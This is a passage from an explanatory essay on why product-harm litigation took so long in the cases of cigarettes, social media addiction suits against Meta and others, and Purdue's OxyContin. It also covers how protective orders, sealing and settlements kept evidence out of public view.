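Frank Lartigue's widow lost too. In *Lartigue v. R. J. Reynolds Tobacco Company* (1963), the Fifth Circuit thought both sides had made a convincing case about causation, and upheld the jury's verdict for two manufacturers. Judge Wisdom wrote that a manufacturer "is not an insurer against the unknowable".

Cigarette companies kept winning in court even though two juries had found that cigarettes helped to cause a man's cancer. The Fifth Circuit published one of those findings in 1962, two years before the Surgeon General's report. But judges also compared cigarettes to butter and called the harm unknowable, so anyone who followed only the results could have thought that the courts had cleared cigarettes.

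The claim that nobody could have known was also weak. Pritchard's experts testified that the medical literature on smoking and lung cancer went back half a century, that one of them began researching the link in 1939, and that another suspected it in the early 1940s and quit smoking. Liggett had apparently tested its cigarettes' effects on people only once, in 1952, and had used the results in its advertising.

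Even so, the early rulings made later claims harder. The judges in *Lartigue* had relied partly on the reasoning of the 1962 *Green* decision. The Florida court rejected that reasoning two months after *Lartigue*, but this did not help smokers in Louisiana. In *Elbert Berry Hudson v. R. J. Reynolds Tobacco Company* (1970), another smoker's case, the Fifth Circuit ruled for the company because it was bound by its own decision in *Lartigue*.

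### How a warning label became a defence

In 1964 the Federal Trade Commission, which polices advertising, adopted a rule requiring cigarette packs and advertisements to warn that smoking "May Cause Death from Cancer and Other Diseases". The industry lobbied Congress, which replaced the rule in 1965 with a milder label that read "Caution: Cigarette Smoking May Be Hazardous to Your Health".

Twenty years later the companies used that law against smokers. Injury claims usually arise under state law, which federal law can override, or preempt, when the two conflict. Congress had barred states from requiring any other health warning on the pack. The companies argued that a jury awarding damages for an inadequate warning would in effect require a different one. The plaintiffs replied that Congress could have expressly banned such lawsuits but had not, and that the companies could have told smokers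 more without changing the label. Michael Pertschuk, who had worked on the 1965 law as a Senate aide, told Levin that the industry "basically wrote the statute" and that nobody in Congress had meant to affect private lawsuits.

Cipollone's case became the main test. She sued in 1983 and died the next year, and her husband continued the suit. In 1986 the Third Circuit sided with the companies on preemption. The trial judge, Lee Sarokin, dismissed several claims in line with the ruling, but protested that a company could now mislead its customers as long as it printed the required label. Two more appeals courts ruled for cigarette makers within four days of each other in 1987, as Time's *Caveat Fumator* reported.

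Preemption complemented the older defences. Tobacco companies answered claims about smoking in the 1940s by arguing that nobody could have known it was harmful, and claims about the 1970s by arguing that the warning label was sufficient.

Cipollone's family could still sue over what Liggett had done before 1966. In June 1988 the jury awarded her husband $400,000 because the company had broken promises made in its advertising. It was the first time an American jury ordered a cigarette maker to pay over a smoker's illness. The jury put 80% of the blame on Cipollone herself, so her estate received nothing for Liggett's failure to warn her. An appeals court set the award aside in 1990.

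In 1992 the Supreme Court ruled that smokers could not sue over inadequate warnings in advertising and promotion after 1969, when Congress had strengthened the labelling law, but could sue over broken promises and deliberate fraud. The family had largely won the argument and was due a new trial, but it dropped the case that November. Its lawyers had spent more than $500,000 on expenses alone, which the original award would not have covered.

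The Supreme Court limited the defence further in 2008, when it allowed smokers in Maine to sue over "light" cigarettes under a state law against deceptive business practices, according to Nolo's *Tobacco and Cigarette Litigation*.

### What changed between 1993 and 1998

Beginning in 1993, whistleblowers released internal documents despite protective orders. The documents showed that companies had manipulated nicotine, suppressed information about health risks and aimed advertising at children. Juries could then compare what executives had known with what they had told the public.

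Plaintiffs' law firms also began to pool their money. In March 1994 about sixty of them, many enriched by asbestos cases, contributed $100,000 each to bring *Castano v. American Tobacco* on behalf of some 90 million smokers. The suit sought compensation for addiction and the cost of quitting, so the firms did not have to prove what had caused each person's cancer. In 1996 an appeals court ruled that the smokers could not sue as a single class because state laws differed too much, but by then the firms had shown that they could afford to fight the industry.

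Mississippi brought the suit that did the most damage to the companies. On 23 May 1994 its attorney general, Mike Moore, sued to recover what the state had spent treating poor people made ill by smoking. Some of the *Castano* lawyers helped pay for the case, according to *Tobacco Litigation Trials*. Because the plaintiff was a state, the companies could not tell a jury that it had chosen to smoke, or investigate its personal life. The legal theory was new, and Rabin thought parts of it shaky, but judges in Mississippi and Minnesota refused to dismiss their states' suits in 1995. Other states followed, and pretrial discovery produced more damaging documents. Engstrom and Rabin regard this kind of disclosure as one of the main benefits of public health litigation.

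By then the companies were spending more than $600 million a year on lawyers. They first negotiated a national deal worth $368.5 billion, but Congress did not approve it. Starting in July 1997 they settled with Mississippi, Florida, Texas and Minnesota for about $40 billion in total. The Minnesota settlement came during closing arguments. In November 1998 they settled with the other 46 states for $206 billion, and no state had obtained a verdict. Smokers learned much about the industry from the documents, but they still had no judgment to rely on.

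Individual smokers did worse than the states. In August 1996 a Florida jury ordered Brown & Williamson to pay $750,000 to Grady Carter, who had lost part of a lung to cancer. An appeals court ruled in 1998 that he had sued too late. Fox News' *Timeline of Tobacco Litigation* records that by February 1999 smokers had won three individual verdicts over conventional cigarettes and lost all three on appeal. Florida's supreme court restored Carter's award in 2000, and the company paid him in 2001. By January 2007 the industry had paid judgments in only six individual cases.

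The federal government won a fuller judgment in 2006, in a racketeering suit it had filed in 1999. After a nine-month trial, Judge Gladys Kessler wrote 1,742 pages on how the companies had deceived the public. An appeals court later upheld most of her decision.

Later trials in Florida suggest that the smokers' lack of money was only part of the problem. After a group lawsuit there, the state's supreme court let sick smokers sue individually without proving again that smoking causes certain diseases, that nicotine is addictive or that the companies had concealed the risks. By July 2019, juries had decided 102 of these cases for smokers and 102 for the companies, and another 54 had ended in mistrials. Many jurors were still unwilling to make a company pay, even though the science was settled and the documents were public.

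### How long it took

| Event | Year | Years from sale (by 1899) | Years from 1928 study | Years from first lawsuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First lawsuit (Lowe) | 1954 | 55 | 26 | 0 |
| First ruling (Pritchard) | 1955 | 56 | 27 | 1 |
| First published jury finding that cigarettes helped to cause a plaintiff's cancer (Green) | 1962 | 63 | 34 | 8 |
| First liability finding (Cipollone, later set aside) | 1988 | 89 | 60 | 34 |
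| First verdict that a smoker eventually kept (Carter) | 1996 | 97 | 68 | 42 |
| Settlement with 46 states | 1998 | 99 | 70 | 44 |
| First final judgment for a smoker (Carter) | 2001 | 102 | 73 | 47 |

The figures counted from 1899 are minimums, since cigarettes were on sale earlier, but they also include years when few Americans smoked. Counting from 1920, when adults averaged about 600 cigarettes a year, would shorten each figure by 21 years and still leave 68 years before the first liability finding.

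The 34 years between Lowe's lawsuit and the Cipollone verdict are harder to excuse. Vioxx patients waited about four years from the first lawsuits to the first liability finding. Slow science can't explain most of the difference, because the Surgeon General published his report ten years after Lowe sued. For the next 24 years, the companies kept denying its findings, and smokers ran out of money trying to prove them.

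## Why social media cases began late

Smokers who sued cigarette companies usually lost, but some had their doctors testify before a jury. People who blamed a website for an injury rarely got that far, because for more than two decades American judges dismissed many of these claims at the start under a federal law Congress passed before social media existed. Facebook began at Harvard in February 2004 and opened to the general public in September 2006. Instagram, which Facebook later bought, launched in October 2010. No jury found their owner, now called Meta, liable for harming young people until March 2026.

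### What Section 230 protects

In 1995 a New York court ruled that Prodigy, an early online service, could be liable for a defamatory post on one of its message boards, partly because Prodigy screened what its users wrote. The ruling gave online companies a reason not to screen anything. Congress responded the next year with Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, part of a package of measures meant to protect children online.

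The central provision of the U.S. Code's *Protection for private blocking and screening of offensive material* is that an online service may not "be treated as the publisher or speaker" of information that somebody else provided. If a user posts a lie about a neighbour, the neighbour can sue the user but not the website. The company is still responsible for what it creates itself, and the AI cases raise the question of whether that includes a chatbot's output.

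In 1997 a federal appeals court ruled that Section 230 protected America Online (AOL) even after it had received a complaint about a harmful post. An anonymous AOL user had advertised T-shirts celebrating the Oklahoma City bombing and told buyers to phone Kenneth Zeran, who had nothing to do with the shirts. Zeran received threatening calls and complained to AOL, which took the advertisement down, but a similar one replaced it. He sued, arguing that once AOL knew about the posts it had a duty to remove them and watch for more. The judges thought that if a complaint were enough to create liability, companies would delete too much or stop checking posts altogether. According to *Section 230* (2024), a guide by the Congressional Research Service, other appeals courts largely adopted this reasoning.

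Courts applied Section 230 well beyond insults and hoaxes. In 2008 an appeals court upheld the dismissal of a suit over a girl who had joined the social network MySpace at 13 and said a man she met through it had assaulted her. Her family complained that MySpace had no serious way of checking users' ages. The judges treated this complaint about the service's design as an attempt to hold MySpace responsible for what its users had published.

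In the *Dyroff* case, a mother whose son had died after buying drugs from another user of a website argued that the site's recommendations and notifications were the operator's own work. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, disagreed and called them neutral tools for helping users communicate, according to Mondaq's *Ninth Circuit's Snap Decision Limits Section 230 Immunity*. *A Product by Any Other Name?* (2024), a law review article, reports that people who sued the dating services Match.com and Grindr as makers of defective products also lost.

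These cases typically ended on a motion to dismiss, before pretrial discovery, so the plaintiffs never saw the companies' internal research and no expert testified about whether the service had hurt anyone. Without Section 230, a company could still rely on the First Amendment's protection of free speech, but a judge would then have to decide whether it covered the particular speech in question. Scholars cited in the Congressional Research Service's *Section 230: A Brief Overview* (2024) argue that Section 230 ends lawsuits faster and more predictably because it applies even when the speech is unlawful. Lawyers working for a share of the winnings had little reason to take cases that were likely to be dismissed.

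### Suing over the design

Congress barely changed Section 230, the law that shields platforms from liability for what their users post. Its one new exception, in 2018, covered sex trafficking. Judges gave plaintiffs an opening in Lemmon v. Snap, a 2021 case about a fatal car crash, when they ruled that Section 230 did not block a claim over the design of Snapchat's speed filter.

Snapchat's Speed Filter let users show on a photo or video how fast they were moving. Two boys died in a high-speed crash in 2017, and their parents sued Snap, the app's owner. They alleged that the filter encouraged the boys to speed, because many users believed the app would reward a picture taken at more than 100 miles an hour. A trial judge dismissed the case under Section 230, but the Ninth Circuit reversed the dismissal on 4 May 2021 in *Lemmon v. Snap*.

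The parents were suing Snap as the maker of a dangerous product, and their claim did not depend on anything a user had posted. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, stressed that the ruling would not have let the parents hold Snap liable for showing their sons other people's speeding videos, even if those videos had encouraged the boys to speed.

Lawyers for young people who felt unable to stop using social media took the same approach. They concentrated on features such as infinite scroll, which keeps a feed from ending, and autoplay, which starts the next video automatically. These features work the same way whatever the posts contain. *Up in Smoke* (Earl, 2025) also points to *Anderson v. TikTok*, a 2024 case about a ten-year-old who died copying a choking "challenge" that TikTok had recommended to her. The Third Circuit ruled that the recommendation was TikTok's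 own expression, so Section 230 did not cover it. This ruling is hard to reconcile with *Dyroff*, in which the Ninth Circuit had treated recommendations as neutral tools.

Alleging a design flaw does not always work. In April 2026 the legal blog internetcases covered two decisions. One held that Section 230 did not bar addiction claims against Meta. In the other, the Ninth Circuit ruled against two members of Myanmar's Rohingya minority who alleged that Facebook's algorithms amplified posts against their people. The harm they described depended much more directly on what other users had written than the harm in the addiction claims did.

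### The leak and the first lawsuits

In September 2021 the Wall Street Journal began publishing articles based on internal documents that Frances Haugen, a former Facebook employee, had copied. The documents showed that the company knew Instagram could harm the mental health and body image of teenagers, especially girls. Section 230 had usually kept plaintiffs from getting such evidence in pretrial discovery, and, as with cigarettes, it came from an insider instead.

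In January 2022 Tammy Rodriguez of Connecticut filed one of the first social media addiction suits, against Meta and Snap, over the death by suicide of her 11-year-old daughter, Selena. Many other families later sued, as did school districts, which wanted the companies to pay for dealing with pupils' mental health problems.

*Lemmon* and the leak came four months apart, so it is hard to say which mattered more. *Lemmon* gave lawyers a way past a motion to dismiss, but it concerned a speedometer and did not show that Instagram was addictive. The leak supplied evidence but did not change the law. Either one alone might have produced some lawsuits, though probably not thousands.

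In October 2022 a panel of federal judges sent the federal cases to one judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers in Oakland. California's state courts grouped theirs before Judge Carolyn Kuhl in Los Angeles at around the same time. By August 2026, American plaintiffs had brought more than 3,000 personal injury claims and about 1,300 school-district suits against Meta, Google, Snap and TikTok, according to Insurance Journal's *Meta Agrees to Pay Up to $18 Billion Over Social Media Claims* (2026). Some cases had already settled without a trial.

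### Two verdicts in two days

The first verdict came in a case outside both of these groups. New Mexico sued Meta in state court in December 2023, alleging that the company knowingly harmed children's mental health and hid what it knew about child sexual exploitation on its platforms. On 24 March 2026 a jury agreed and found thousands of violations, each with a separate penalty, for a total of $375 million. ABC News' *A look at major lawsuits against Meta and other social media companies* (2026) reports that in August the judge ordered Meta to pay another $567 million to address the harm, and to limit users under 18 to 90 hours a month.

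On 25 March a Los Angeles jury gave the first verdict for an individual. The plaintiff, a 20-year-old woman known in court as K.G.M., said that she had become addicted to social media as a child and that it had worsened her mental health problems. The jury found that negligence by Meta and Google's YouTube was a substantial factor in harming her. It awarded $3 million in compensation and $3 million in punitive damages. TikTok and Snap had settled with her before the trial.

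Meta and Google asked Judge Kuhl to overturn the verdict or order a new trial. She refused on 9 June, according to MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict* (2026). Meta filed its notice of appeal on 7 July. ABC News' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict* (2026) reports that Google also planned to appeal, and that Meta would challenge the New Mexico verdict too. Neither verdict is a final judgment until those challenges end, and Carol Ernst's Vioxx case shows how much can change on appeal.

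### The states settle

In October 2023, two months before New Mexico sued, a large group of states jointly sued Meta in federal court, and their case became part of the Oakland proceeding. In the summer of 2026, Judge Gonzalez Rogers refused to end the case by summary judgment, except on some issues, according to Law360's *Meta Social Media Addiction MDL Headed For August Trial*. California, Colorado, Kentucky and New Jersey went to trial first on behalf of the 29 states then in the suit. *Four States Take Meta to Trial in California* (Bansal, 2026) explains that the eight jurors would only advise the judge, who would make the final ruling.

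The states had chosen claims that avoided some of the hardest questions about causation. Under consumer protection and children's privacy laws, penalties depend on how often a company broke the rules, so a state need not prove what caused any one child's depression. Mississippi had used a similar advantage against tobacco companies. Fines for each violation can add up to an enormous total when a service has millions of young users, and Meta calculated that losing could cost it as much as $1.4 trillion.

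The trial opened on 18 August and ended eight days later, when Meta agreed to settle. Headline figures of $17 billion or $18 billion overstate what it promised:

| Part of the settlement | Amount |
|---|---|
| Guaranteed to the states over ten years | $12.19 billion |
| Maximum for the same states | $17.1 billion |
| Separate agreement with Texas | up to $1 billion |

Meta will pay the difference between the first two sums only if YouTube and TikTok adopt similar safety measures and together pay a matching amount, according to *Meta reaches landmark $18 billion settlement with states* (Ortutay, Chan and Huamani, 2026). The guaranteed money averages about $1.2 billion a year, or 0.6% of Meta's 2025 revenue of $201 billion. Judge Gonzalez Rogers approved the deal the day Meta announced it (Law360, *Meta Judge Quickly OKs $17B Deal Over Social Media Harms*).

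The changes to the apps may matter more than the money. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026) lists a two-hour daily limit and a block between midnight and 6 a.m. for users under 18, and only a parent can lift either one. Meta must also use robust measures to detect underage users, 18 years after the MySpace family lost a case that depended partly on age checks.

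But by settling, the states gave up the chance of a ruling. Meta denied the allegations and admitted no liability, and the judge never decided whether the company had broken the law. The deal also ended a separate trial in Tennessee's own courts. Florida refused to join because its attorney general thought the terms too weak. Arturo Béjar, a former Meta engineering director who had testified for the states, told the Associated Press that nobody should take the settlement as an "all clear" for Instagram. He objected that it lets Meta define harm.

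### Why the first trial is slow and the rest settle

K.G.M.'s trial took five weeks. Trying 3,000 such claims back to back in one courtroom would take about 288 years, so judges rely on consolidated proceedings and a few bellwether trials.

Handling thousands of claims together delays the first trial because the early plaintiffs have to wait for work that benefits all of them. The judge appoints lead lawyers and rules on objections involving several companies and the laws of many states. The two sides exchange documents, question witnesses, and argue over which experts may testify. Then they choose the test cases. Later plaintiffs can rely on the same documents and experts, and mostly have to prove the facts of their own cases. Protective orders had prevented smokers who sued tobacco companies from sharing evidence in this way.

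New Mexico, which sued alone, got a verdict in about 27 months. The states in the Oakland group waited nearly 34 months for their trial to start. This fits the idea that grouping delays the first case, but Tennessee also sued in its own courts and was still in trial in late August 2026, so grouping can't explain all of the difference.

Neither case was slow compared with the federal median of 37.0 months from filing to a jury trial. But that official figure leaves out everyone who is still waiting. A person who sued in January 2022 and has had no trial by December 2026 has waited almost five years, and will be counted only if a trial takes place.

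The second Los Angeles trial shows how consolidation speeds up later cases. Reuters' *Meta, Snap Face Major US Legal Test* (2026) described it on 28 October as only the second trial with individual plaintiffs. The plaintiffs were K.D.B., an 18-year-old Mississippi woman, and S.J., a 16-year-old girl, and the two remaining defendants were Meta and Snap. Meta settled with K.D.B. on undisclosed terms on 30 October, during jury selection, according to MyNewsLA's *Woman Settles With Meta; She, Second Plaintiff Proceed to Trial vs. Snap* (2026). Snap settled with both plaintiffs on 2 November. They had already settled with TikTok and YouTube, as Reuters' *Snap settles with two teens during trial* (2026) reports, so the trial ended before a jury heard any evidence.

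Both women settled within days of reaching a courtroom, seven months after K.G.M.'s verdict. Settlements are usually good for the people who sue, because they avoid the risk of losing and a long appeal, but the public learns much less from them than from a verdict. More than 3,000 people have brought personal injury claims, and the public still has only one jury's view of one woman's injuries.

### Where the years went

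The times in the table start from the day each service opened to the public. Facebook's would be about two and a half years longer if they started from its launch at Harvard.

| Event | Date | Years from Facebook's public opening | Years from Instagram's launch | Years from first addiction suits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Lemmon* ruling | May 2021 | 14.6 | 10.6 | – |
| Leak of internal documents | September 2021 | 15.0 | 10.9 | – |
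| First addiction suits | January 2022 | 15.3 | 11.3 | 0 |
| First liability findings | March 2026 | 19.5 | 15.5 | 4.2 |
| States' settlement | August 2026 | 19.9 | 15.9 | 4.6 |
| Final judgment in either March case | None by December 2026 | more than 20 | more than 16 | more than 4.8 |

The social media addiction cases took a little over four years to get from the first suits to the first liability finding. That is about as long as the Vioxx cases took and a small fraction of the 34 years that smokers needed. Courts handled the cases at a fairly normal speed, and most of the delay came before anyone sued.

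Section 230 explains only part of the delay. Few teenagers had Instagram in 2010, and heavy use takes time to do damage. Parents also had to connect a child's depression with an app that most of the child's friends used too. But judges dismissed the suits against MySpace, Grindr and the website in *Dyroff* under Section 230 before anyone examined the evidence. If one of those cases had reached discovery, internal research on young users might have come out years before Haugen copied it.

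### What the companies argue

Meta says that teenagers' mental health is "profoundly complex and cannot be linked to a single app", and it is hard to prove that social media caused a teenager's illness. Depression, anxiety and eating disorders were common before social media. Surveys that find more of them among heavy users can't easily show which came first, because an unhappy teenager may go online more. Any one case also has other possible causes, and Meta's lawyers told the Los Angeles jury that K.G.M.'s troubles had a great deal to do with her family life.

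Under California law, Meta's argument about complexity is less effective in court than it would be in a scientific journal. The jury had to decide only whether the companies' negligence was a substantial factor in the plaintiff's harm, meaning more than a trivial one. Negligence did not have to be the main cause, so a juror could accept nearly all of Meta's argument and still find against the company. For the same reason, the verdict doesn't show how many other teenagers Instagram has harmed.

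The other defence is free speech. In 1974 the Supreme Court ruled that the First Amendment protects a newspaper's choice of what to print and how to present it, and some lower courts have extended this protection to search engines and social media. On this view, a company that decides what appears in a feed, and in what order, is acting as an editor. The reasoning in *Anderson* could help the companies here, because if recommendations are TikTok's own expression, TikTok has a stronger claim to First Amendment protection even though it loses Section 230 protection.

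The two sides disagree most about whether design can be separated from content. The companies can argue that an endless feed of dull posts would hook nobody, so the plaintiffs are really complaining about what people posted. The plaintiffs can answer that autoplay starts the next video whatever it shows, and that a company can add a stopping point without removing any posts. During K.G.M.'s trial, the defendants repeatedly objected that questions were straying into content. Meta's notice of appeal did not set out its arguments. If the appeal judges decide that the jury blamed the companies for other people's posts, K.G.M. could lose her $6 million without any court finding that Instagram was safe for her.

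## How opioid settlements kept evidence out of public view

K.G.M.'s lawyers presented her evidence in open court, where reporters could hear it. By 2004, lawyers for West Virginia had gathered strong evidence about the painkiller OxyContin, but they had agreed to keep it secret, and the state settled before trial. Most doctors and patients could not learn what the evidence contained until 2016, when a newspaper reported on leaked copies.

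Purdue Pharma, which the Sackler family owned, began selling OxyContin in 1996. Each pill held a large dose of oxycodone, an opioid stronger than morphine, and released it slowly. Purdue's sales staff told doctors that one pill relieved pain for twelve hours, and that this steady dose made the drug less addictive than other opioids. For many patients, the relief wore off sooner. Some users found they could crush the pills and take the whole dose at once.

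### From patients' suits to state settlements

Within about five years of OxyContin's launch, people who had become addicted and relatives of people who had died were suing, but judges ended many of their cases before trial. In 2003 a federal judge in Florida ruled against the parents of a man who had died after misusing the drug. The next year a federal judge in Virginia ruled against patients who had also taken other opioids, because they could not show that OxyContin in particular had harmed them. Purdue's lawyers could blame the customer and dispute that the drug had caused that person's injury, much as the cigarette companies had done.

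In 2001 West Virginia became the first state to sue Purdue, accusing it of misleading doctors about the risks of OxyContin. Purdue handed over thousands of pages of internal records under a protective order. When the company asked Judge Booker Stephens to dismiss the case, the state filed some of those pages to show why a jury should hear it. Both sides agreed to file them under seal, so the court kept them but the public couldn't read them. In 2004 Stephens ruled that the evidence could convince a jury. Purdue settled almost at once for $10 million, and the sealed pages went into a courthouse vault. *How judges added to the grim toll of opioids* (Reuters, 2019) quotes Stephens as saying he sealed them "because both sides agreed and asked me to".

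The sealed records showed that OxyContin had worn off early in Purdue's own test patients. When doctors complained, sales staff advised bigger doses, which are more dangerous. Purdue's claim that the drug lasted twelve hours mattered commercially because insurers would not pay a high price for a drug that worked much like cheaper ones. Other records in the case described how Purdue blocked an early attempt to limit the drug, which officials in other states might have found useful to know. According to AJMC's *WVa Health Officials Thwarted in Effort to Slow OxyContin Epidemic*, officials at West Virginia's employee health plan had wanted to reserve OxyContin for terminally ill cancer patients. Purdue prevented this by paying rebates to the company that managed the plan's drug benefits.

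At least 16 other judges let Purdue's documents stay sealed, without giving a reason, in suits filed between 2001 and 2007. HBO and the Washington Post were still trying to unseal the records of another West Virginia case from 2001 two decades later (Mountain State Spotlight, *For 20 years Purdue Pharma has kept OxyContin records sealed*, 2021).

Federal prosecutors brought criminal charges in 2007, and a Purdue affiliate pleaded guilty to misleading doctors about OxyContin's risk of addiction and abuse. The company paid $600 million, and three executives admitted guilt but served no time. Much of the evidence behind the conviction was not made public. The prosecutors' internal memo on what Purdue had known came out only in 2018, when the New York Times reported on it. In a court filing in the same case, Purdue still insisted that OxyContin was "indisputably safe and effective" when patients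 took it as directed.

Kentucky sued Purdue in October 2007 and settled in December 2015 for $24 million. Purdue admitted no wrongdoing, and the state agreed to destroy its copies of about 17 million pages. The court still held the sealed filings, so STAT, a health news site, asked for them in March 2016. Judge Steven Combs ordered their release that May, but Purdue appealed and the filings stayed sealed. An appeals court sided with STAT in December 2018, and Kentucky's supreme court declined to hear the case in August 2019, almost three and a half years after STAT's request.

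In February 2019 STAT and ProPublica published the leaked 2015 deposition of Richard Sackler, a former president of Purdue. It included 1997 emails in which Sackler supported a plan to let doctors go on believing, wrongly, that oxycodone was weaker than morphine.

### Two trials that did not last

Oklahoma's lawsuit was the first by a state against an opioid maker to go through a full trial. Purdue had settled for $270 million in March 2019, leaving Johnson & Johnson, which sold other opioids, as the main defendant. The state argued that Johnson & Johnson had created a public nuisance, an old legal category for conduct that harms a whole community. Judge Thad Balkman agreed in August 2019 and ordered the company to pay $572 million, which he later cut to $465 million to correct an arithmetic error. The Oklahoma Supreme Court reversed the judgment in November 2021, ruling that nuisance law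 did not cover the sale of a lawful product.

Two weeks after that reversal, a jury in Cleveland returned the first federal jury verdict of the opioid litigation, finding that the pharmacy chains CVS, Walgreens and Walmart had helped create a public nuisance in two Ohio counties. Judge Dan Polster, who was handling the consolidated proceeding, ordered them to pay $650.6 million. The federal appeals court then asked the Ohio Supreme Court whether state law allowed such a claim. In December 2024 the Ohio court ruled that it did not, which removed the legal basis for the verdict.

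Both rulings were about the legal theory and did not clear the companies of the conduct examined at trial. Because witnesses had testified in open court for weeks, the evidence stayed public even though the governments lost the money. In 2004, West Virginia had instead accepted a settlement that brought in money but kept the evidence out of public view.

### Purdue's bankruptcy

Purdue filed for bankruptcy in September 2019, while thousands of suits were pending. A bankruptcy filing automatically halts lawsuits, and the people suing become creditors who vote on a plan to divide the company's assets. In 2021 the judge approved a plan that would also have protected the Sacklers, who had not filed for bankruptcy, from civil suits. The Supreme Court rejected that protection in June 2024.

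Under the revised deal, creditors who accept a smaller payment may keep their right to sue the Sackler family, according to Bloomberg Government's *Purdue Pharma Gets Court Nod for Bankruptcy Exit, Sackler Deal*. More than 99% of the creditors who voted supported the deal. The court confirmed the plan on 18 November 2025, and it took effect on 1 May 2026 (Purdue Pharma, *Notice of Plan Effectiveness*, 2026). Purdue closed that day, and Knoa Pharma, a new company owned by a nonprofit foundation, took over its business.

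The settlement is worth about $7.4 billion, of which the Sacklers are to pay $6.5 to $7 billion over 15 years. Individual victims will share up to $865 million, about 12% of the total, according to *Purdue Pharma completes chapter 11 restructuring*, by the law firm Davis Polk. Most of the rest will go to governments and other creditors. ElevenFlo's *Purdue Pharma* reports that appeals against the plan were still pending after it took effect. *Sacklers lyxvilla ska säljas* (Colliander, 2026) reports that in late October the bankruptcy judge refused to pause the sale of Richard Sackler's mansion.

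Purdue Pharma's bankruptcy plan pays people without a jury deciding their claims, but it may reveal more than a trial would have. Purdue Pharma (2021) promised a public repository that would open with about 13.7 million documents and eventually hold tens of millions, including many that lawyers would normally keep confidential. When the court approved the revised plan in November 2025, the company was still planning to create the repository, Hartford Business Journal reported.

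### The deaths in the meantime

The table sets these dates beside federal counts of opioid overdose deaths, which include heroin and illegally made fentanyl.

| Event | Year | Years from launch | US opioid deaths that year |
|---|---|---|---|
| OxyContin launched | 1996 | 0 | – |
| West Virginia sues | 2001 | 5 | 9,500 |
| West Virginia settles | 2004 | 8 | 13,800 |
| Guilty plea | 2007 | 11 | 18,500 |
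| Kentucky settles | 2015 | 19 | 33,100 |
| Newspaper reports on the sealed evidence | 2016 | 20 | 42,200 |
| Oklahoma judgment (later reversed) | 2019 | 23 | 49,900 |
| First federal jury verdict (later undone) | 2021 | 25 | 80,400 |
| Purdue's bankruptcy plan takes effect | 2026 | 30 | – |

Reuters put the number of deaths between West Virginia's settlement and the 2016 leak at 245,000. That figure indicates how much was at stake, but not how many of the deaths resulted from sealing the evidence. By 2016, more deaths involved heroin and fentanyl than prescription pills, although many people who used those drugs had started on pills.

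Katherine Clark, a member of Congress from Massachusetts, told Reuters that doctors would have prescribed less OxyContin if the evidence had come out earlier. That is plausible, since doctors who knew that the drug wore off early would have had reason to distrust the sales pitch. But some of the danger was already public. The FDA had put a boxed warning on the label in 2001, and the guilty plea made national news in 2007, yet sales passed $2 billion in 2008. Releasing the evidence earlier might have had just as little effect. The evidence did help later plaintiffs, because many suits filed after 2016 cited the newspaper report and the original records.

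### How a case ends in silence

Secrecy usually starts with the protective order, since lawyers have to exchange documents before they can argue about them. Federal judges may grant one only for "good cause". *Secrecy by Stipulation* (Engstrom, Engstrom and colleagues, 2024) tested how strictly judges apply that rule. It used software trained to find protective orders in the dockets (lists of filings) of more than 2.2 million federal cases filed from 2005 to 2012. When both sides asked for an order together, judges granted it about 96% of the time. Of the 727 judges who ruled on at least 25 joint requests, 392 never refused one.

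A high approval rate could mean that lawyers ask only when they have a good reason, so the researchers also read 300 of the orders. Only 32% mentioned good cause, and 17% tied it to the facts of the case. At least 78% of the time, judges signed what the lawyers had drafted without changing it. Some judges may have raised objections informally before the lawyers filed anything. If that were common, judges should have approved joint requests that lawyers had to resubmit unusually often, but they denied 7.7% of those, compared with 4.1% overall.

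Sealing is supposed to be harder, because it hides what a judge relied on to make a decision. Most appeals courts require a compelling reason and specific findings. A follow-up study, Engstrom, Engstrom and colleagues (2026), in *[Sealed Document]*, estimated that judges grant at least 90% of requests. Opponents contested only about one request in 14, and three quarters of requests received no response. In a sample of more than 600 orders, about half cited any legal standard, 10% applied it to the case, and 3% contained a specific finding of fact. More than half sealed an entire filing. Judge Stephens's reasoning in West Virginia was therefore typical of sealing orders.

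A 2025 study by law professor Elizabeth Rowe, which Engstrom and colleagues cite, found that third parties intervened in fewer than 0.3% of recent federal cases with a motion to seal. STAT's legal fight in Kentucky was unusual because most sealed files never attract a news organisation with the money and patience to sue for them.

Neither of Engstrom's teams measured how much of the hidden material concerned danger, but Reuters tried to. Its reporters reviewed the dockets of 115 of the largest federal consolidated proceedings over defective products from the previous twenty years, which covered nearly 250,000 lawsuits. They inferred what the sealed papers contained from unredacted passages and other public filings. They found that judges had sealed evidence relevant to public health or safety in about half of the proceedings, and had given no explanation in 85% of those. The reporters could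 have missed hidden evidence that left no trace in public, and they did not cover state courts, where West Virginia and Kentucky had sued.

Two of the reporters, Dan Levine and Lisa Girion, also told a House subcommittee that at least 65% of federal product-liability cases contained sealed material (*Testimony of Dan Levine and Lisa Girion*, 2019). Engstrom's group found a sealed document in only about 3% of all federal civil cases, and in 10% of those that reached summary judgment. Much of the difference probably arises because product-liability claims are often consolidated, and one sealing order can then cover thousands of lawsuits.

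A confidential settlement can then end the case permanently. Both sides agree by contract not to reveal the terms, as several families who sued over chatbots have done, and may also agree to return or destroy documents. States usually have to disclose what they receive, so the public knew that Purdue paid West Virginia $10 million, but not why. Some private settlements never become known, so nobody can count them all.

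Many cases end without a ruling the public can read. Trials are rare, most federal appeal decisions go unpublished, and only about a third of federal civil cases involve a dispositive motion, such as a motion to dismiss or for summary judgment. State trial judges' rulings rarely appear in law reports. Stephens's 2004 ruling was the best public sign that the evidence against Purdue was strong, but a doctor in another state was unlikely to come across it.

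An arbitration clause is a contract term, often in the small print for a phone or an app, under which the customer agrees to let a private arbitrator decide any claim instead of a court. There is no jury, usually no public file, and no precedent for later customers. Patients don't normally sign a contract with a drug maker, so these clauses did little to protect Purdue. They matter more for products that come with terms of service. Imre Szalai, a law professor, found in 2019 that 81 of the 100 largest American companies had used arbitration agreements with consumers.

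### The case for secrecy

Hardly anyone wants to abolish protective orders, because a patient who sues over a drug has to hand over medical records, and a rival company could sue just to see a formula. Defenders of the current practice also say that secrecy saves time, since a company that fears publicity will fight over every document. They argue that without guaranteed confidentiality, companies would turn to arbitration or persuade courts to allow less discovery. The Heritage Foundation's *'Sunshine' Should Not Trump Privacy in Civil Litigation* adds that a civil suit is generally a dispute between private parties, and filing one should not open their files to everyone.

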